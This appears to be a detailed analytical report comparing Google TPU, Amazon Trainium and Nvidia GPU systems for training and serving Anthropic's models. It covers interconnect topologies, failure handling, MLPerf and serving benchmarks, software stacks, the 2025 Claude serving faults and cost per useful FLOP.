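If every chip in a k × k × k torus sends equal amounts of data to all the others, half of each chip's data has to cross the cut that divides the torus in half. The k³/2 chips on one side share 2k² links across that cut, which limits each chip to 8/k times the speed of a single link. Ironwood's links run at 100 GB/s, so the limit is 200 GB/s per chip in a 64-chip cube and 50 GB/s in a slice of 4,096 chips. A switched group avoids this slowdown if its switches can carry all the traffic at full speed.

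If a chip has 16,000 tokens to send, each represented by 8,000 one-byte numbers, and each token goes to eight experts, the chip sends about 1 GB of data.

| System | Chips sharing the experts | All-to-all GB/s per chip | Time to send 1 GB per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2, one UltraServer | 64 | 128 | 7.8 ms |
| Ironwood, 4 × 4 × 4 | 64 | 200 | 5.0 ms |
| GB200, one rack | 72 | 900 | 1.1 ms |
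| Trainium2, eight UltraServers | 512 | 29 | 35 ms |
| Ironwood, 8 × 8 × 8 | 512 | 100 | 10 ms |
| GB200, 64 GPUs in each of eight racks | 512 | 57 | 17.5 ms |
| Ironwood, 16 × 16 × 16 | 4,096 | 50 | 20 ms |

Sending the results back takes about as long again, and both transfers happen in every layer that has experts. Within one group, the GB200 is 4.5 times as fast as Ironwood and seven times as fast as Trainium2, whose slower links between servers hold it back. At 512 chips, Ironwood overtakes the GB200 because seven-eighths of Nvidia's traffic then has to leave the rack. By 4,096 chips, Ironwood's advantage has disappeared. Nvidia's design is therefore best when the experts fit in one rack, and Google's is best when they need several hundred chips.

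Google can recover some of the loss by changing the wiring. Its optical switches can connect the cubes in a "twisted" torus, which shortens the longest routes in slices that aren't perfect cubes. In tests on TPU v4, Jouppi and colleagues found that this raised all-to-all throughput by 63 per cent on a 4 × 4 × 8 slice and by 31 per cent on a 4 × 8 × 8 slice. Green and colleagues used an optimisation program to design less regular patterns for the same hardware, and in simulation these were on average 1.6 times as fast as the best torus. Google hasn't announced that it uses these patterns.

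Google dropped the torus for TPU 8i, its serving chip. It uses a layout called Boardfly instead, which fully connects the chips on each small board, the boards in each group, and then the groups. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that data needs at most seven hops to cross 1,024 chips, compared with 16 on an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. Fewer hops mean shorter delays, which matter when a model produces an answer one token at a time.

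### When a chip fails

When one chip fails, the chips that depend on its results have to stop. After the operator replaces or bypasses the failed part, training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state, and the chips repeat the work done since then.

Even reliable hardware fails often at this scale. Suppose each chip, with its share of cables and servers, fails once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. A full Ironwood pod would then have a failure every five and a half hours. If each failure stopped work for ten minutes, the pod would lose about 3 per cent of its time. With 500,000 chips, there would be a failure every six minutes, and a run that needed ten minutes to restart would make no progress. A run that large has to be able to continue without the failed part, for example by leaving one copy of the model out of the sum until it recovers.

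On a torus, a failed chip also breaks the rings that pass through it. Google takes the whole cube out of the slice and uses the optical switches to connect a spare cube in its place (Gupta and Krishnan, 2025, *From silicon to softmax*). The spare can be anywhere in the pod, and no one has to move a cable. If only a link fails, Google can instead route traffic around it through neighbouring chips.

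Figures from Jouppi and colleagues show how much the optical switches help. A TPU v4 pod had 4,096 chips and 1,024 host computers, each of which was out of service between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the time. If each host were out of service 1 per cent of the time and failures were independent, all 1,024 would be working at once only 0.003 per cent of the time. But a single cube depends on only 16 hosts, which would all be working 85 per cent of the time. On average, 54 of the 64 cubes would be usable, enough for a job on 3,072 chips with six cubes to spare. Jouppi and colleagues found that, with fixed wiring, Google would need hosts that worked 99.9 per cent of the time to get reasonable output from the pod.

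Google is aiming for TPU 8t to spend more than 97 per cent of its time on useful work, a measure called goodput, according to NAND Research. Google has not yet shown this on a run of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Trainium2 also connects its chips in a torus, but without optical switches. A failed chip breaks a ring in each of three directions, and Amazon can't connect a spare in its place without moving cables. For a job that uses whole UltraServers, the simplest fix is to move the work to another UltraServer. Amazon should be able to find one easily because it can be anywhere on the EFA network, but the move also takes 63 working chips out of the run.

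In an Nvidia rack, no GPU passes on traffic for the others, so if one fails, the other 71 can still communicate at full speed. An operator could run a job on 64 of the 72 GPUs and keep eight as spares, which would leave a ninth of the rack idle. Trainium3 should have the same advantage, since it also uses switches. But a failed switch can affect many chips at once. *Routing for AI training and inference* (Lapukhov, 2025) describes a simple network for eight-GPU servers in which each GPU in a server connects to a different switch. This network has no protection against a switch failure, which would cut off one GPU in every server from the scale-out network.

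A large cluster can lose many chips at once if each failure also takes working chips out of use. If repairs took a day, the hypothetical cluster of 500,000 chips would have about 240 broken chips at any time. Before counting any spares, 3 per cent of the cluster would be idle if each broken chip took 64 chips out of use, compared with less than 0.1 per cent if it took out only itself.

### Large pods or fast switches

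Google's case for large pods is strongest for pretraining. Adding up gradients needs only links between neighbours, and a pod gives this traffic much more bandwidth than InfiniBand or EFA does. Google also showed that a torus works for long runs when it trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, for 50 days on TPU v4 pods at 57.8 per cent of their peak throughput. According to the textbook, a torus is also much cheaper and simpler to wire, since each chip needs the same number of links whatever the pod's size.

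Few jobs need a whole pod, however. On one day in November 2022, 43 per cent of the slices in use on TPU v4 had 64 chips or fewer, and 8 per cent had 2,048 or more. Google's largest jobs have surely grown since then, but for many other jobs the main benefit of a large pod is that Google can divide it easily.

Nvidia's design seems better suited to mixture-of-experts models, as long as the experts fit in a rack. SemiAnalysis credits the direct links between all 72 GPUs for the GB200's lead in serving large models of this kind. Switched links are also easier to program, because it makes little difference which GPU in a rack does which part of the work. On a torus, the developer has to match each kind of parallelism to a dimension of the slice. Jouppi and colleagues made jobs 1.2 to 2.3 times as fast by changing the shape of the slice and the way they split the model, so a poor choice can slow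 a job considerably. Nvidia's system takes some expertise too. Its standard communication library works best for large, regular transfers, and Hazy Research reports that developers can get much better performance on complicated all-to-all traffic by writing their own code.

Google and Amazon have both moved towards Nvidia's approach. Amazon dropped the torus in Trainium3, and Google dropped it in TPU 8i, to speed up all-to-all traffic. Google kept the torus only in TPU 8t, which it designed for pretraining. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's design, so outsiders can't tell how much of Claude's traffic is all-to-all.

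Trainium2's raw bandwidth understates how well its chips are connected, because each chip does less arithmetic per second and so needs less data. Relative to its BF16 throughput, an UltraServer has more than twice the all-to-all bandwidth of an Ironwood cube and about half that of a GB200 rack. The UltraServer's small capacity is a more serious limitation. It has about half the memory and a quarter of the throughput of a GB200 rack, so Anthropic has to split a large model across more UltraServers, and the links between them are only half as fast as Nvidia's.

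## Measured performance and the software behind it

Google's Ironwood serves a large model in 8-bit precision about as fast as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs do, which roughly matches their specifications. There is much less evidence for Trainium, and Amazon seems never to have entered its chips in the main public test of training speed. Trainium2's peak throughput is about a quarter of a Blackwell GPU's. No public test seems to compare all three companies' chips, let alone at Anthropic's scale. The largest runs in the latest round of the training test used 10,240 chips, about 2 per cent of the number Amazon had running in Indiana in October 2025.

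### MLPerf Training

The industry consortium MLCommons runs the test, MLPerf Training. Entrants train a standard model until it reaches a set accuracy, and the shortest time wins. Google's only entry in the June 2026 round seems to have used Nvidia GPUs, since Google describes it in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) as running across several NVLink groups. In November, Google (2026) published ten results from a mix of Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia Blackwell GPUs.

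Nvidia's systems had the fastest time on all seven benchmarks in November, according to NVIDIA (2026), so Ironwood did not win any of them outright. The fastest time often goes to whoever enters the most chips, so these results don't establish how the two compare chip for chip. Schilling (2026) reported in *MLPerf Training v6.1* that Google was keeping pace with Nvidia, but Google had entered both Nvidia's chips and its own, so that finding may not reflect Ironwood's performance.

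A selection of Nvidia results shows what the test measures. Chip-minutes are the number of chips multiplied by the time.

| Round | Model | Chips | Minutes | Chip-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5,120 Blackwell | 10 | 51,200 |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 GB200 | 7.07 | 57,900 |
| June 2026 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4,096 GB300 | 9.77 | 40,000 |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2,048 GB300 | 5.54 | 11,300 |
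| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 8,192 GB300 | 2.02 | 16,500 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 GB300 | 8.03 | 8,200 |
| November 2026 | DeepSeek-V3 | 1,024 Rubin | 4.14 | 4,200 |
| November 2026 | Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 1,024 Rubin | 10.44 | 10,700 |

The fastest runs are often the least efficient. CoreWeave, a cloud company, trained DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times as fast with four times as many GPUs and described this as near-linear scaling, but the larger cluster used 46 per cent more chip-minutes. Some of the loss may come from the training method rather than the network, because larger clusters usually process more examples per update, and beyond some point the extra examples help less. Nvidia did better at a smaller scale, with about 97 per cent efficiency when it went from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*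 (Koparkar, 2026).

Vendors tune their entries heavily, so a good result shows what a chip can do when experts have optimised one particular model for it. In June, the server maker HPE trained Llama 3.1 405B on a single GB300 rack in 475 minutes, then cut the time to 50 minutes on the same hardware by using smaller batches and shortening the warm-up (the early phase in which the size of each update gradually rises). HPE did this in MLPerf's open division, which gives entrants more freedom than the closed division where vendors usually compete, but the training recipe can evidently affect training time more than several generations of chip improvements.

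The runs are also too short to test reliability. If each chip fails once every 50,000 hours, as in the earlier example, a cluster of 8,192 has a failure about every six hours. A two-minute run will almost always finish before one happens.

Amazon was not among the 24 organisations that MLCommons (2026) listed for the June round. Its absence is weak evidence against Trainium, since a company that sells much of its output to one customer has little reason to put engineers to work on a public benchmark. Ironwood was also missing from an MLPerf test of serving speed earlier in 2026, as The Decoder noted, but later did well in a similar test.

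### How much of the gap on paper remains

Even between two generations of Nvidia chip, measured performance differs much less than peak specifications do. A Rubin GPU has about 3.5 times the peak FP8 throughput of a GB300 GPU, 2.3 times the FP4 throughput and 2.75 times the memory bandwidth. With equal numbers of GPUs, Nvidia measured a speed-up of 2 times on DeepSeek-V3 and between 1.4 and 1.6 times on the other six benchmarks. The lowest were for reinforcement learning and a recommendation system. Rubin's measured lead should grow as Nvidia improves the chip's software. The company has already reported faster times on three of the benchmarks, in reruns that MLCommons has not verified.

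Power limits can also keep a chip below its rated performance. The benchmarking firm KRAI ran one MLPerf task on two Nvidia products of the same generation, the GH200 and the H200. The GH200s took 30 to 35 per cent longer. KRAI attributed this largely to their drawing about 510 watts instead of 700.

The best public evidence on Ironwood's performance is a serving test by SemiAnalysis. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes it as the first by a third party. SemiAnalysis ran Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, in FP8 on Ironwood and on the B200 and B300, the Blackwell versions Nvidia sells for eight-GPU servers. The prompts were about 8,000 tokens long and the answers about 1,000.

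When each user received about 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second per chip, counting prompts and answers. That was about 5 per cent more than the B200's 8,903 and the B300's 8,925. However, Ironwood users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. At most of the faster response speeds, the Nvidia chips also processed more tokens than Ironwood. Ironwood had a clearer advantage in cost, which depends on what a buyer pays for each chip.

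The test conditions left out two of Nvidia's strengths. Blackwell can serve models in FP4, which Ironwood doesn't support natively, though Ibarra and colleagues warn that FP4 lowers the quality of the answers. Nvidia's software also makes good use of disaggregated serving, in which some chips process prompts while others generate answers. With it, a GB300 rack did about 30 per cent more work per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. Google has used the technique internally for years but had not yet fully optimised its software for outside customers to use it. Ironwood's results also reflect the hundreds of hours Google's engineers spent tuning the TPU software for this one model.

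No comparable test seems to exist for Trainium. Anthropic trains and serves Claude on more than a million Trainium2 chips, which is good evidence that they work at scale but doesn't show how many GPUs would do the same work. Differences in rated throughput are therefore still the best public guide to Trainium's speed, though the comparison of Rubin and GB300 suggests that they can predict measured performance poorly.

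### Utilisation and precision

A training run's utilisation depends on which peak throughput the developer uses as the baseline. For example, Nvidia reported in June 2026 that a GB300 GPU did 1,648 trillion operations per second when training DeepSeek-V3. That is 33 per cent of the chip's FP8 peak but 66 per cent of its BF16 peak. The FP8 figure is more meaningful here because Nvidia did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers.

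Confusing the FP8 and BF16 peaks would give an absurd result on Trainium3. Its FP8 peak is almost four times its BF16 peak, so a run at 30 per cent of the FP8 peak would be at 113 per cent of the BF16 peak. Companies sometimes exploit the ambiguity. Lynskey's *Google TPUs Series* points out that many of Google's headline claims compare Ironwood in FP8 with its predecessor in BF16, which alone doubles Ironwood's apparent advantage. When both chips use BF16, Ironwood is about 2.5 times as fast.

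A faster chip can also have lower utilisation. Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent utilisation in BF16 when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024, or about 400 trillion operations per second per chip. Nvidia's 33 per cent on the GB300 amounts to about four times as many operations per second per chip. Utilisation tends to fall at lower precision because the arithmetic gets faster while some other steps, such as waiting for the network, take just as long.

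Measured performance also depends on which operations are counted. Nvidia's run processed 6,338 tokens per second per GPU, and DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token. The usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives 1,407 trillion operations per second per GPU, or 28 per cent of the FP8 peak. Nvidia's higher figure probably includes work that the rule leaves out, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

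The best-known utilisation figure for TPUs is 57.8 per cent, from Google's PaLM run in 2022, but it includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Without the repeats, utilisation was 46.2 per cent. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude on any chip, and nobody seems to have published one for a large run on Trainium2. Estimates of Anthropic's training compute therefore have to use utilisation figures from other companies' chips and models.

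MLPerf avoids most of these problems by measuring how long a system takes to train a model to a given accuracy. Entrants can use 4-bit numbers if the model still reaches that accuracy, and in June they did so in several ways.

### CUDA, XLA and Neuron

Software can change a chip's speed almost as much as a new generation of hardware. Nvidia's result of 1,648 trillion operations per second on DeepSeek-V3 was 27 per cent higher than the same GPU's result three months earlier, and the whole gain came from software.

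Much of this work concerns kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on an accelerator, such as multiplying two matrices. Nvidia's CUDA is a system for writing and running kernels, with large libraries of ready-made ones. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a Python library that calls the CUDA kernels for them. They seldom have to write their own kernels unless they want more speed than the libraries provide.

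One of Nvidia's improvements shows what kernel engineers do. In a mixture-of-experts model, the number of tokens sent to each expert changes constantly. The GPU used to wait while the server's CPU read those numbers and issued the next instructions. Nvidia rewrote the kernels to read the numbers directly from the GPU's own memory, so that the GPU could run a whole training step without waiting for the CPU. It also fused several kernels into one, which reduces reads and writes to memory. Together these changes made DeepSeek-V3 train more than 8 per cent faster, and a much smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, 93 per cent faster.

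Google relies more on a compiler, XLA. A developer usually describes the whole calculation in JAX, a Python library, and XLA divides it into operations that suit the TPU. Developers therefore have fewer kernels to write by hand. When XLA's version of an operation is too slow, they can write the kernel themselves in Pallas, Google's language for TPU kernels.

Amazon's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA is Neuron, which includes a compiler and libraries for Trainium. Its Neuron Kernel Interface gives programmers direct control over the chip's separate engines and its on-chip memory. Neuron has far fewer users than CUDA, so a developer is less likely to find that someone else has already written a fast kernel or discovered a bug.

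Outside developers write in PyTorch, which is partly why they have found TPUs hard to use. Google's earlier solution translated PyTorch operations into JAX, which caused many problems, according to Ibarra and colleagues. A newer system, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device, although it still relies on XLA and Pallas. By November 2026, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici considered TPUs a viable alternative to CUDA (*The Iron(wood) Throne*, 2026). The improvement in software matters more to new customers than to Anthropic, which was already serving Claude on TPUs in 2025.

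### Moving a model to another chip

A model's parameters stay the same when a developer moves it to a new make of chip, but much of the code around them has to change. The developer has to express the model in a form the new compiler accepts, split it across the chips, replace the slowest kernels and check that the outputs are still correct.

A model can be hard to divide evenly among devices. Qwen3.5's attention step, in which each token draws on earlier ones, has 32 parts called query heads, which share only two sets of cached data. Eight devices can take four query heads each, but the two sets of data can't be split evenly among them. The usual solution is to copy each set to four devices, which wastes memory. For busy servers, Google's engineers instead gave each device its own group of conversations, with both sets of cached data for them, and spread only the experts across all eight.

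Small delays also add up across a model's layers. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, Google saved 80 microseconds per layer by combining two transfers between chips into one. The model needs the transfer in 58 layers, so this saved about 4.6 milliseconds for each step of an answer. A model that writes 50 tokens per second, one at a time, has only 20 milliseconds for each token.

Anthropic also does this kind of work for Trainium. In November 2024 the company announced that its engineers were writing low-level Trainium kernels, contributing to Neuron and working with Amazon's chip designers on future generations. When the companies expanded their deal in April 2026, Andy Jassy mentioned progress they had "made together on custom silicon". Neither company has said which features of Trainium3 or Trainium4 came from Anthropic's requests, but a customer that knows what models it plans to build can help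 Trainium's designers choose the size of each engine.

AI models that write kernels could make switching between chips much less work, and Anthropic has both the models and a strong reason to use them this way. As of late 2026, there is little public evidence of how much it has done so. Getting one model to run well on Ironwood took hundreds of engineering hours, which suggests that the work still takes considerable expert effort, at least for software that outside customers will use.

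### The faults of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three software faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Some users suspected that Anthropic had lowered quality to save computing power. The company denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand and blamed the faults alone, in an account quoted in *17th September 2025* (Willison, 2025).

The most widespread problem was a routing error that sent some requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. It affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ (2025).

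The second came from a wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers, which caused errors when Claude chose its next token, so some answers contained unexpected characters. It affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The third involved the XLA compiler. To choose the next token, Claude calculates a probability for each candidate, and the software keeps only the most likely ones, an operation called top-k. Anthropic used an approximate version that runs faster on TPUs. On 25 August it deployed new code for choosing tokens, which exposed a bug in the compiler. The compiled program could then return the wrong candidates and sometimes drop the most likely token.

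Anthropic first noticed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and withdrew the code for that model on 4 September. It withdrew the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after realising that users' complaints about that model fitted the same pattern. Engineers could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4, but withdrew the code for that model too as a precaution. They then worked with Google's compiler team on a fix, and switched to an exact top-k with higher precision.

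Only the compiler bug was specific to TPUs. A company with one make of chip can also make routing errors and choose bad settings, but using several platforms made the faults harder to diagnose. Anthropic explained that each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic began deploying the routing fix on 4 September, and it took two weeks to reach every cloud. FAUN.dev's timeline dates its completion to 16 September on Google's cloud and 18 September on Amazon's.

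### The benefits of several platforms

Anthropic (2026) claims that using several kinds of chips lets it match each job to the chips that suit it best, giving customers better performance and greater resilience. Forlini reports, citing the prospectus, that the software that places jobs on different chips also lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

Matching jobs to chips is plausible given how much the chips differ. Generating long answers requires memory bandwidth, which Trainium2 provides with relatively little power, while pretraining benefits from Ironwood's throughput and large pods. But Anthropic hasn't published how it divides jobs among the chips or how much this saves, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the effort of maintaining several sets of kernels.

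The 2025 faults partly support the claim about resilience. For example, the compiler bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds. In a larger failure, however, Anthropic could move customers to another make of chip only if it had spare capacity on those chips, and it has been short of capacity for much of 2026.

Existing contracts also limit Anthropic's bargaining power. It owes Google and Amazon a total of more than $230 billion, even if it moves its work elsewhere. It can still make suppliers compete for new purchases. The biggest advantage may be that it can use almost any large block of accelerators that comes up for sale. When it needed capacity quickly in 2026, it could sign contracts for Trainium, TPUs and SpaceXAI's Nvidia GPUs within a few months.

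## What the computing costs

Anthropic probably pays less per unit of training arithmetic for Google's TPUs than it would for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, roughly a quarter less if both run at the same utilisation. Amazon's Trainium2 seems to be good value for work limited by memory, but not for training. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a 10 per cent saving would be worth about $4 billion a year.

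An hourly price means little without the chip's speed and utilisation. The formula that combines them is:

cost per useful FLOP = price per chip-hour ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

Suppose one chip costs 40 per cent less than another per peak FLOP, but reaches 30 per cent utilisation while the other reaches 40 per cent. Each FLOP of useful work then costs 0.6 × 40/30 = 0.8 times as much, a saving of 20 per cent. At 24 per cent utilisation, there would be no saving.

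### What Amazon and Google claim

Amazon (2024) claimed at launch that Trainium2 offered 30 to 40 per cent better price-performance than its P5e and P5en servers. Those servers use Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers* still made this comparison in June 2026, more than a year after Nvidia's much faster GB200 had reached customers.

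Getting 30 to 40 per cent more work per dollar means paying 23 to 29 per cent less for the same work. Amazon could calculate such a figure from data sheets alone. A 16-chip Trainium2 server has 31 per cent more peak FP8 throughput than a server with eight H200s, so at the same rental price it would provide 31 per cent more peak throughput per dollar. Amazon also sets both rental prices, so the claim partly reflects what it charges for Nvidia's chips.

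Andy Jassy used the lower figure in his 2026 letter to shareholders, which Amazon summarised on its website. He put Trainium2's advantage in work per dollar at about 30 per cent over "comparable GPUs", and Trainium3's at another 30 to 40 per cent over Trainium2. Together these would give Trainium3 about 1.7 to 1.8 times the work per dollar of the comparable GPUs. If those GPUs are still H200s, the claim doesn't show that Trainium3 beats Blackwell.

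Google and Anthropic both cited price-performance when they announced their TPU deal in October 2025, but neither gave a number.

### Trainium in SemiAnalysis' cost models

SemiAnalysis estimates total cost of ownership, which covers buying, financing, powering and operating a system over its life. In a 2024 analysis, Patel and colleagues described how Amazon kept Trainium2 hardware cheap. Amazon used copper cables wherever they could reach, because optical links often cost ten times as much for the same bandwidth. Cables and connectors came to nearly $1,000 per chip. Amazon also chose a network layout that has more congestion but needs fewer optical parts.

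Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues (2025) compared Trainium2 with Nvidia's GB200 in *Amazon's AI Resurgence*. They found that the GB200 costs much less per effective training FLOP, but that Trainium2 is highly competitive on cost per token and per unit of memory bandwidth.

These results fit the chips' specifications. Trainium2 has 36 per cent of a GB200 GPU's memory bandwidth but only 27 per cent of its BF16 throughput. If a Trainium2 chip cost 36 per cent as much per hour as a GB200, the two would cost the same per unit of bandwidth, but each peak FLOP would cost about a third more on Trainium2. Ontiveros and colleagues think Anthropic accepted the higher cost per FLOP because its plans relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which needs bandwidth more than arithmetic. Amazon's claim can also be true, since it compares Trainium2 with an older GPU.

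In December 2025, Patel and colleagues reported Amazon's own claims about Trainium3's utilisation. With hand-written kernels, Amazon claims about 60 per cent in BF16 on ordinary language models and more than 40 per cent on mixtures of experts such as DeepSeek's. With standard PyTorch software, the figures were 43 per cent and 20 to 30 per cent respectively.

Those percentages are high, but the peak they are measured against is low. At 40 per cent, a Trainium3 chip does about 270 trillion useful operations per second in BF16. Nvidia's run on DeepSeek-V3, which used a lot of 8-bit arithmetic, reached about 1,400 trillion per GB300 GPU, counted in the standard way. To match the GPU's cost per useful FLOP, a Trainium3 chip would have to cost less than a fifth as much per hour. If it ran in FP8 at the same utilisation as the GPU, it would match at half the hourly cost. Trainium3's value for training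 therefore depends heavily on whether Anthropic can use 8-bit arithmetic.

### Ironwood in SemiAnalysis' cost models

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, estimated that Anthropic pays Google $1.60 an hour for each Ironwood chip it rents. By their estimate, this is up to 30 per cent less than a GB200 costs and 41 per cent less than a GB300, which implies about $2.29 and $2.71 an hour for the Nvidia GPUs. The formula uses these hourly costs and each chip's FP8 peak to give the cost of 10^26 useful FLOP.

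| Chip | Price per chip-hour | Utilisation | Cost of 10^26 useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | $1.60 | 40% | $24 million |
| Ironwood | $1.60 | 30% | $32 million |
| GB200 | $2.29 | 30% | $42 million |
| GB300 | $2.71 | 30% | $50 million |

Ironwood costs Anthropic 52 per cent less per useful FLOP than Nvidia's GB300, assuming 40 per cent utilisation on Ironwood and 30 per cent on the GB300. If Ironwood also ran at 30 per cent, the saving would be 36 per cent, or 24 per cent against a GB200 at the same utilisation. Ironwood would break even with the GB300 if its own utilisation fell to 19 per cent.

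Patel and colleagues expect higher utilisation on Ironwood for two reasons. Anthropic employs former Google compiler experts who can write efficient TPU code, and Nvidia's advertised peaks are based on clock speeds that its chips can't sustain within their power limits. Even in tests of pure matrix multiplication, Nvidia's H100 generation reached only about 80 per cent of its peak, and Blackwell reached between 70 and 80 per cent.

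The 30 per cent baseline utilisation for Nvidia is close to what the company has reported in FP8. The 40 per cent for Ironwood has less support, because Google's PaLM result came from 16-bit arithmetic on a much older TPU. The comparison at equal utilisation is therefore more reliable.

The September 2026 serving test used measured rather than assumed performance, but its hourly costs were still estimates. The table shows Ibarra and colleagues' results for Qwen3.5 in FP8.

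| Condition | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user receives 100 tokens per second | $0.181 per million tokens | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Median response takes 20 seconds | $0.098 per million tokens | $0.106 | $0.132 |

Ironwood was 19 per cent cheaper than the B200 in the first case and 8 per cent cheaper in the second. Its best result came at 20 tokens per second per user, where it served 50 per cent more tokens per dollar, a cost saving of about a third. The B200 was cheaper at a few settings, including a median response time of around 30 seconds.

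### Rental prices and large deals

Public price lists are little help in checking these estimates. Spheron, which rents out GPUs and so competes with Google, reports that Google's pricing page covers two older kinds of TPU but not Ironwood. Google offers its newest chips to large customers first, at negotiated prices.

Patel and colleagues split Anthropic's million TPUs into 400,000 that Broadcom would sell in finished racks for about $10 billion and 600,000 that Google would rent out for about $42 billion. That is about $25,000 for each chip sold and $70,000 for each chip rented. The rental figure includes the building, electricity, operation and Google's profit. At $1.60 an hour, $70,000 pays for almost exactly five years of use, so the rental figure and the hourly price are probably the same estimate.

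Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI gives the clearest actual price. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 Nvidia chips, which works out to about $5.27 per chip-hour. That is more than three times the estimate for Ironwood and nearly twice SemiAnalysis' figure for owning and running a GB300. Anthropic pays much of the difference because it needed capacity quickly and can soon cancel.

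Anthropic's minimum payment to Amazon is probably less than the full price of the capacity in the contract. Anthropic promised more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts, which would be about $2 billion per gigawatt per year if it used all 5 gigawatts throughout. At $1.60 per chip-hour, a gigawatt of Ironwoods would cost $8 billion to $13 billion a year, and Amazon is very unlikely to be charging a quarter of that or less. Anthropic will probably either spend well above the minimum or use the full 5 gigawatts for only a few of the ten years.

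### The price of a gigawatt

The loans behind Anthropic's leased TPUs are stronger evidence about cost, because investors have committed money against specific equipment. Epoch AI reports $34.5 billion of debt for somewhat more than a gigawatt of TPU systems, or a little under $34.5 billion per gigawatt. The five Fluidstack data centres have $15.2 billion of debt for 1.43 gigawatts, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, the TPU systems and data centres have about $45 billion of debt per gigawatt.

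A common estimate for a data centre full of Nvidia GPUs is $50 billion per gigawatt, with $35 billion for chips and the rest mainly for buildings and power equipment. The TPU total looks 10 per cent lower, but it is based on debt, and owners usually put in some of their own money as well. TeraWulf, for example, has promised to pay whatever is needed to finish its buildings. Counting that money could easily eliminate the difference.

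The building debt also varies between sites, from $7.7 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to $13.3 billion at River Bend and Meridian Arc, perhaps because some developers borrowed a larger share of the cost. The average still agrees with an outside benchmark. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that two SpaceX clusters cost $2.7 billion per gigawatt to build, about a quarter of the industry norm, which puts the norm at around $11 billion. The $2.7 billion can't include the chips, which would cost more than ten times as much.

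A gigawatt of TPUs costs about as much as a gigawatt of Nvidia GPUs, so TPUs save money only if they do more computing per gigawatt.

| System | Hardware cost per gigawatt | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Hardware cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | $35 billion | 1.2 million | $29,000 |
| Ironwood | $34.5 billion (debt only) | 1.4–2.1 million | $16,000–25,000 |

On these figures, Ironwood's hardware is 16 to 44 per cent cheaper for the same peak throughput. The range is wide because estimates of Ironwood's power needs differ so much. SemiAnalysis' figure of a 24 per cent saving against the GB200 is within that range.

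But the debt suggests that SemiAnalysis set the price of each TPU too low. A gigawatt can power 600,000 to 920,000 Ironwoods, so $34.5 billion is $37,500 to $57,500 per chip, well above the $25,000 in the 2025 estimate. Spread over five years, that is $0.86 to $1.31 per chip-hour before interest, electricity or the building. Ibarra and colleagues' results imply that they assumed a total of about $1.21 per chip-hour, including those costs. Hardware prices may have risen since 2025, or the racks may include equipment that the earlier estimate left out. If Nvidia's prices also rose, Ironwood's relative advantage could remain.

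A gigawatt of Trainium2 has only 750,000 to 880,000 H100-equivalents, so its hardware would have to cost $22 billion to $26 billion to match the GB200's cost per H100-equivalent. No published figure shows whether it does.

### Who keeps the margin

Google and Amazon can undercut Nvidia mainly because they avoid its gross margin of about 75 per cent. If that margin applied to all $35 billion of hardware in a gigawatt, the hardware would cost about $9 billion to make and Nvidia's gross profit would be $26 billion. Patel and colleagues note that Nvidia earns a high margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, network cards and cables. Google pays Broadcom's margin mostly on the TPU silicon. Google and Amazon cannot avoid all of the $26 billion, because they also have to pay for chip design and software.

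Amazon keeps its partners' share especially small. Annapurna Labs buys the components for most Trainium3 chips directly, which leaves less revenue for Alchip, which does the physical design. Amazon also saves on buildings. Its halls at New Carlisle are nearly identical to an air-cooled design it used in Virginia in 2021, whereas many competitors have redesigned theirs for liquid cooling at a much higher cost per megawatt.

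Anthropic benefits only if its suppliers pass these savings on. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost for Ironwood at about $1.03 per chip-hour, so the estimated rent of $1.60 is 55 per cent higher. The estimates come from different dates, which exaggerates the gap. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis put Google's cost 44 per cent below that of a GB200, or at about $1.28, and the rent would be 25 per cent above that. In the serving test at 20 tokens per second, using Google's cost instead of a customer's raises Ironwood's advantage over the B200 in tokens per dollar from 50 to 77 per cent, but only Google gets the larger advantage.

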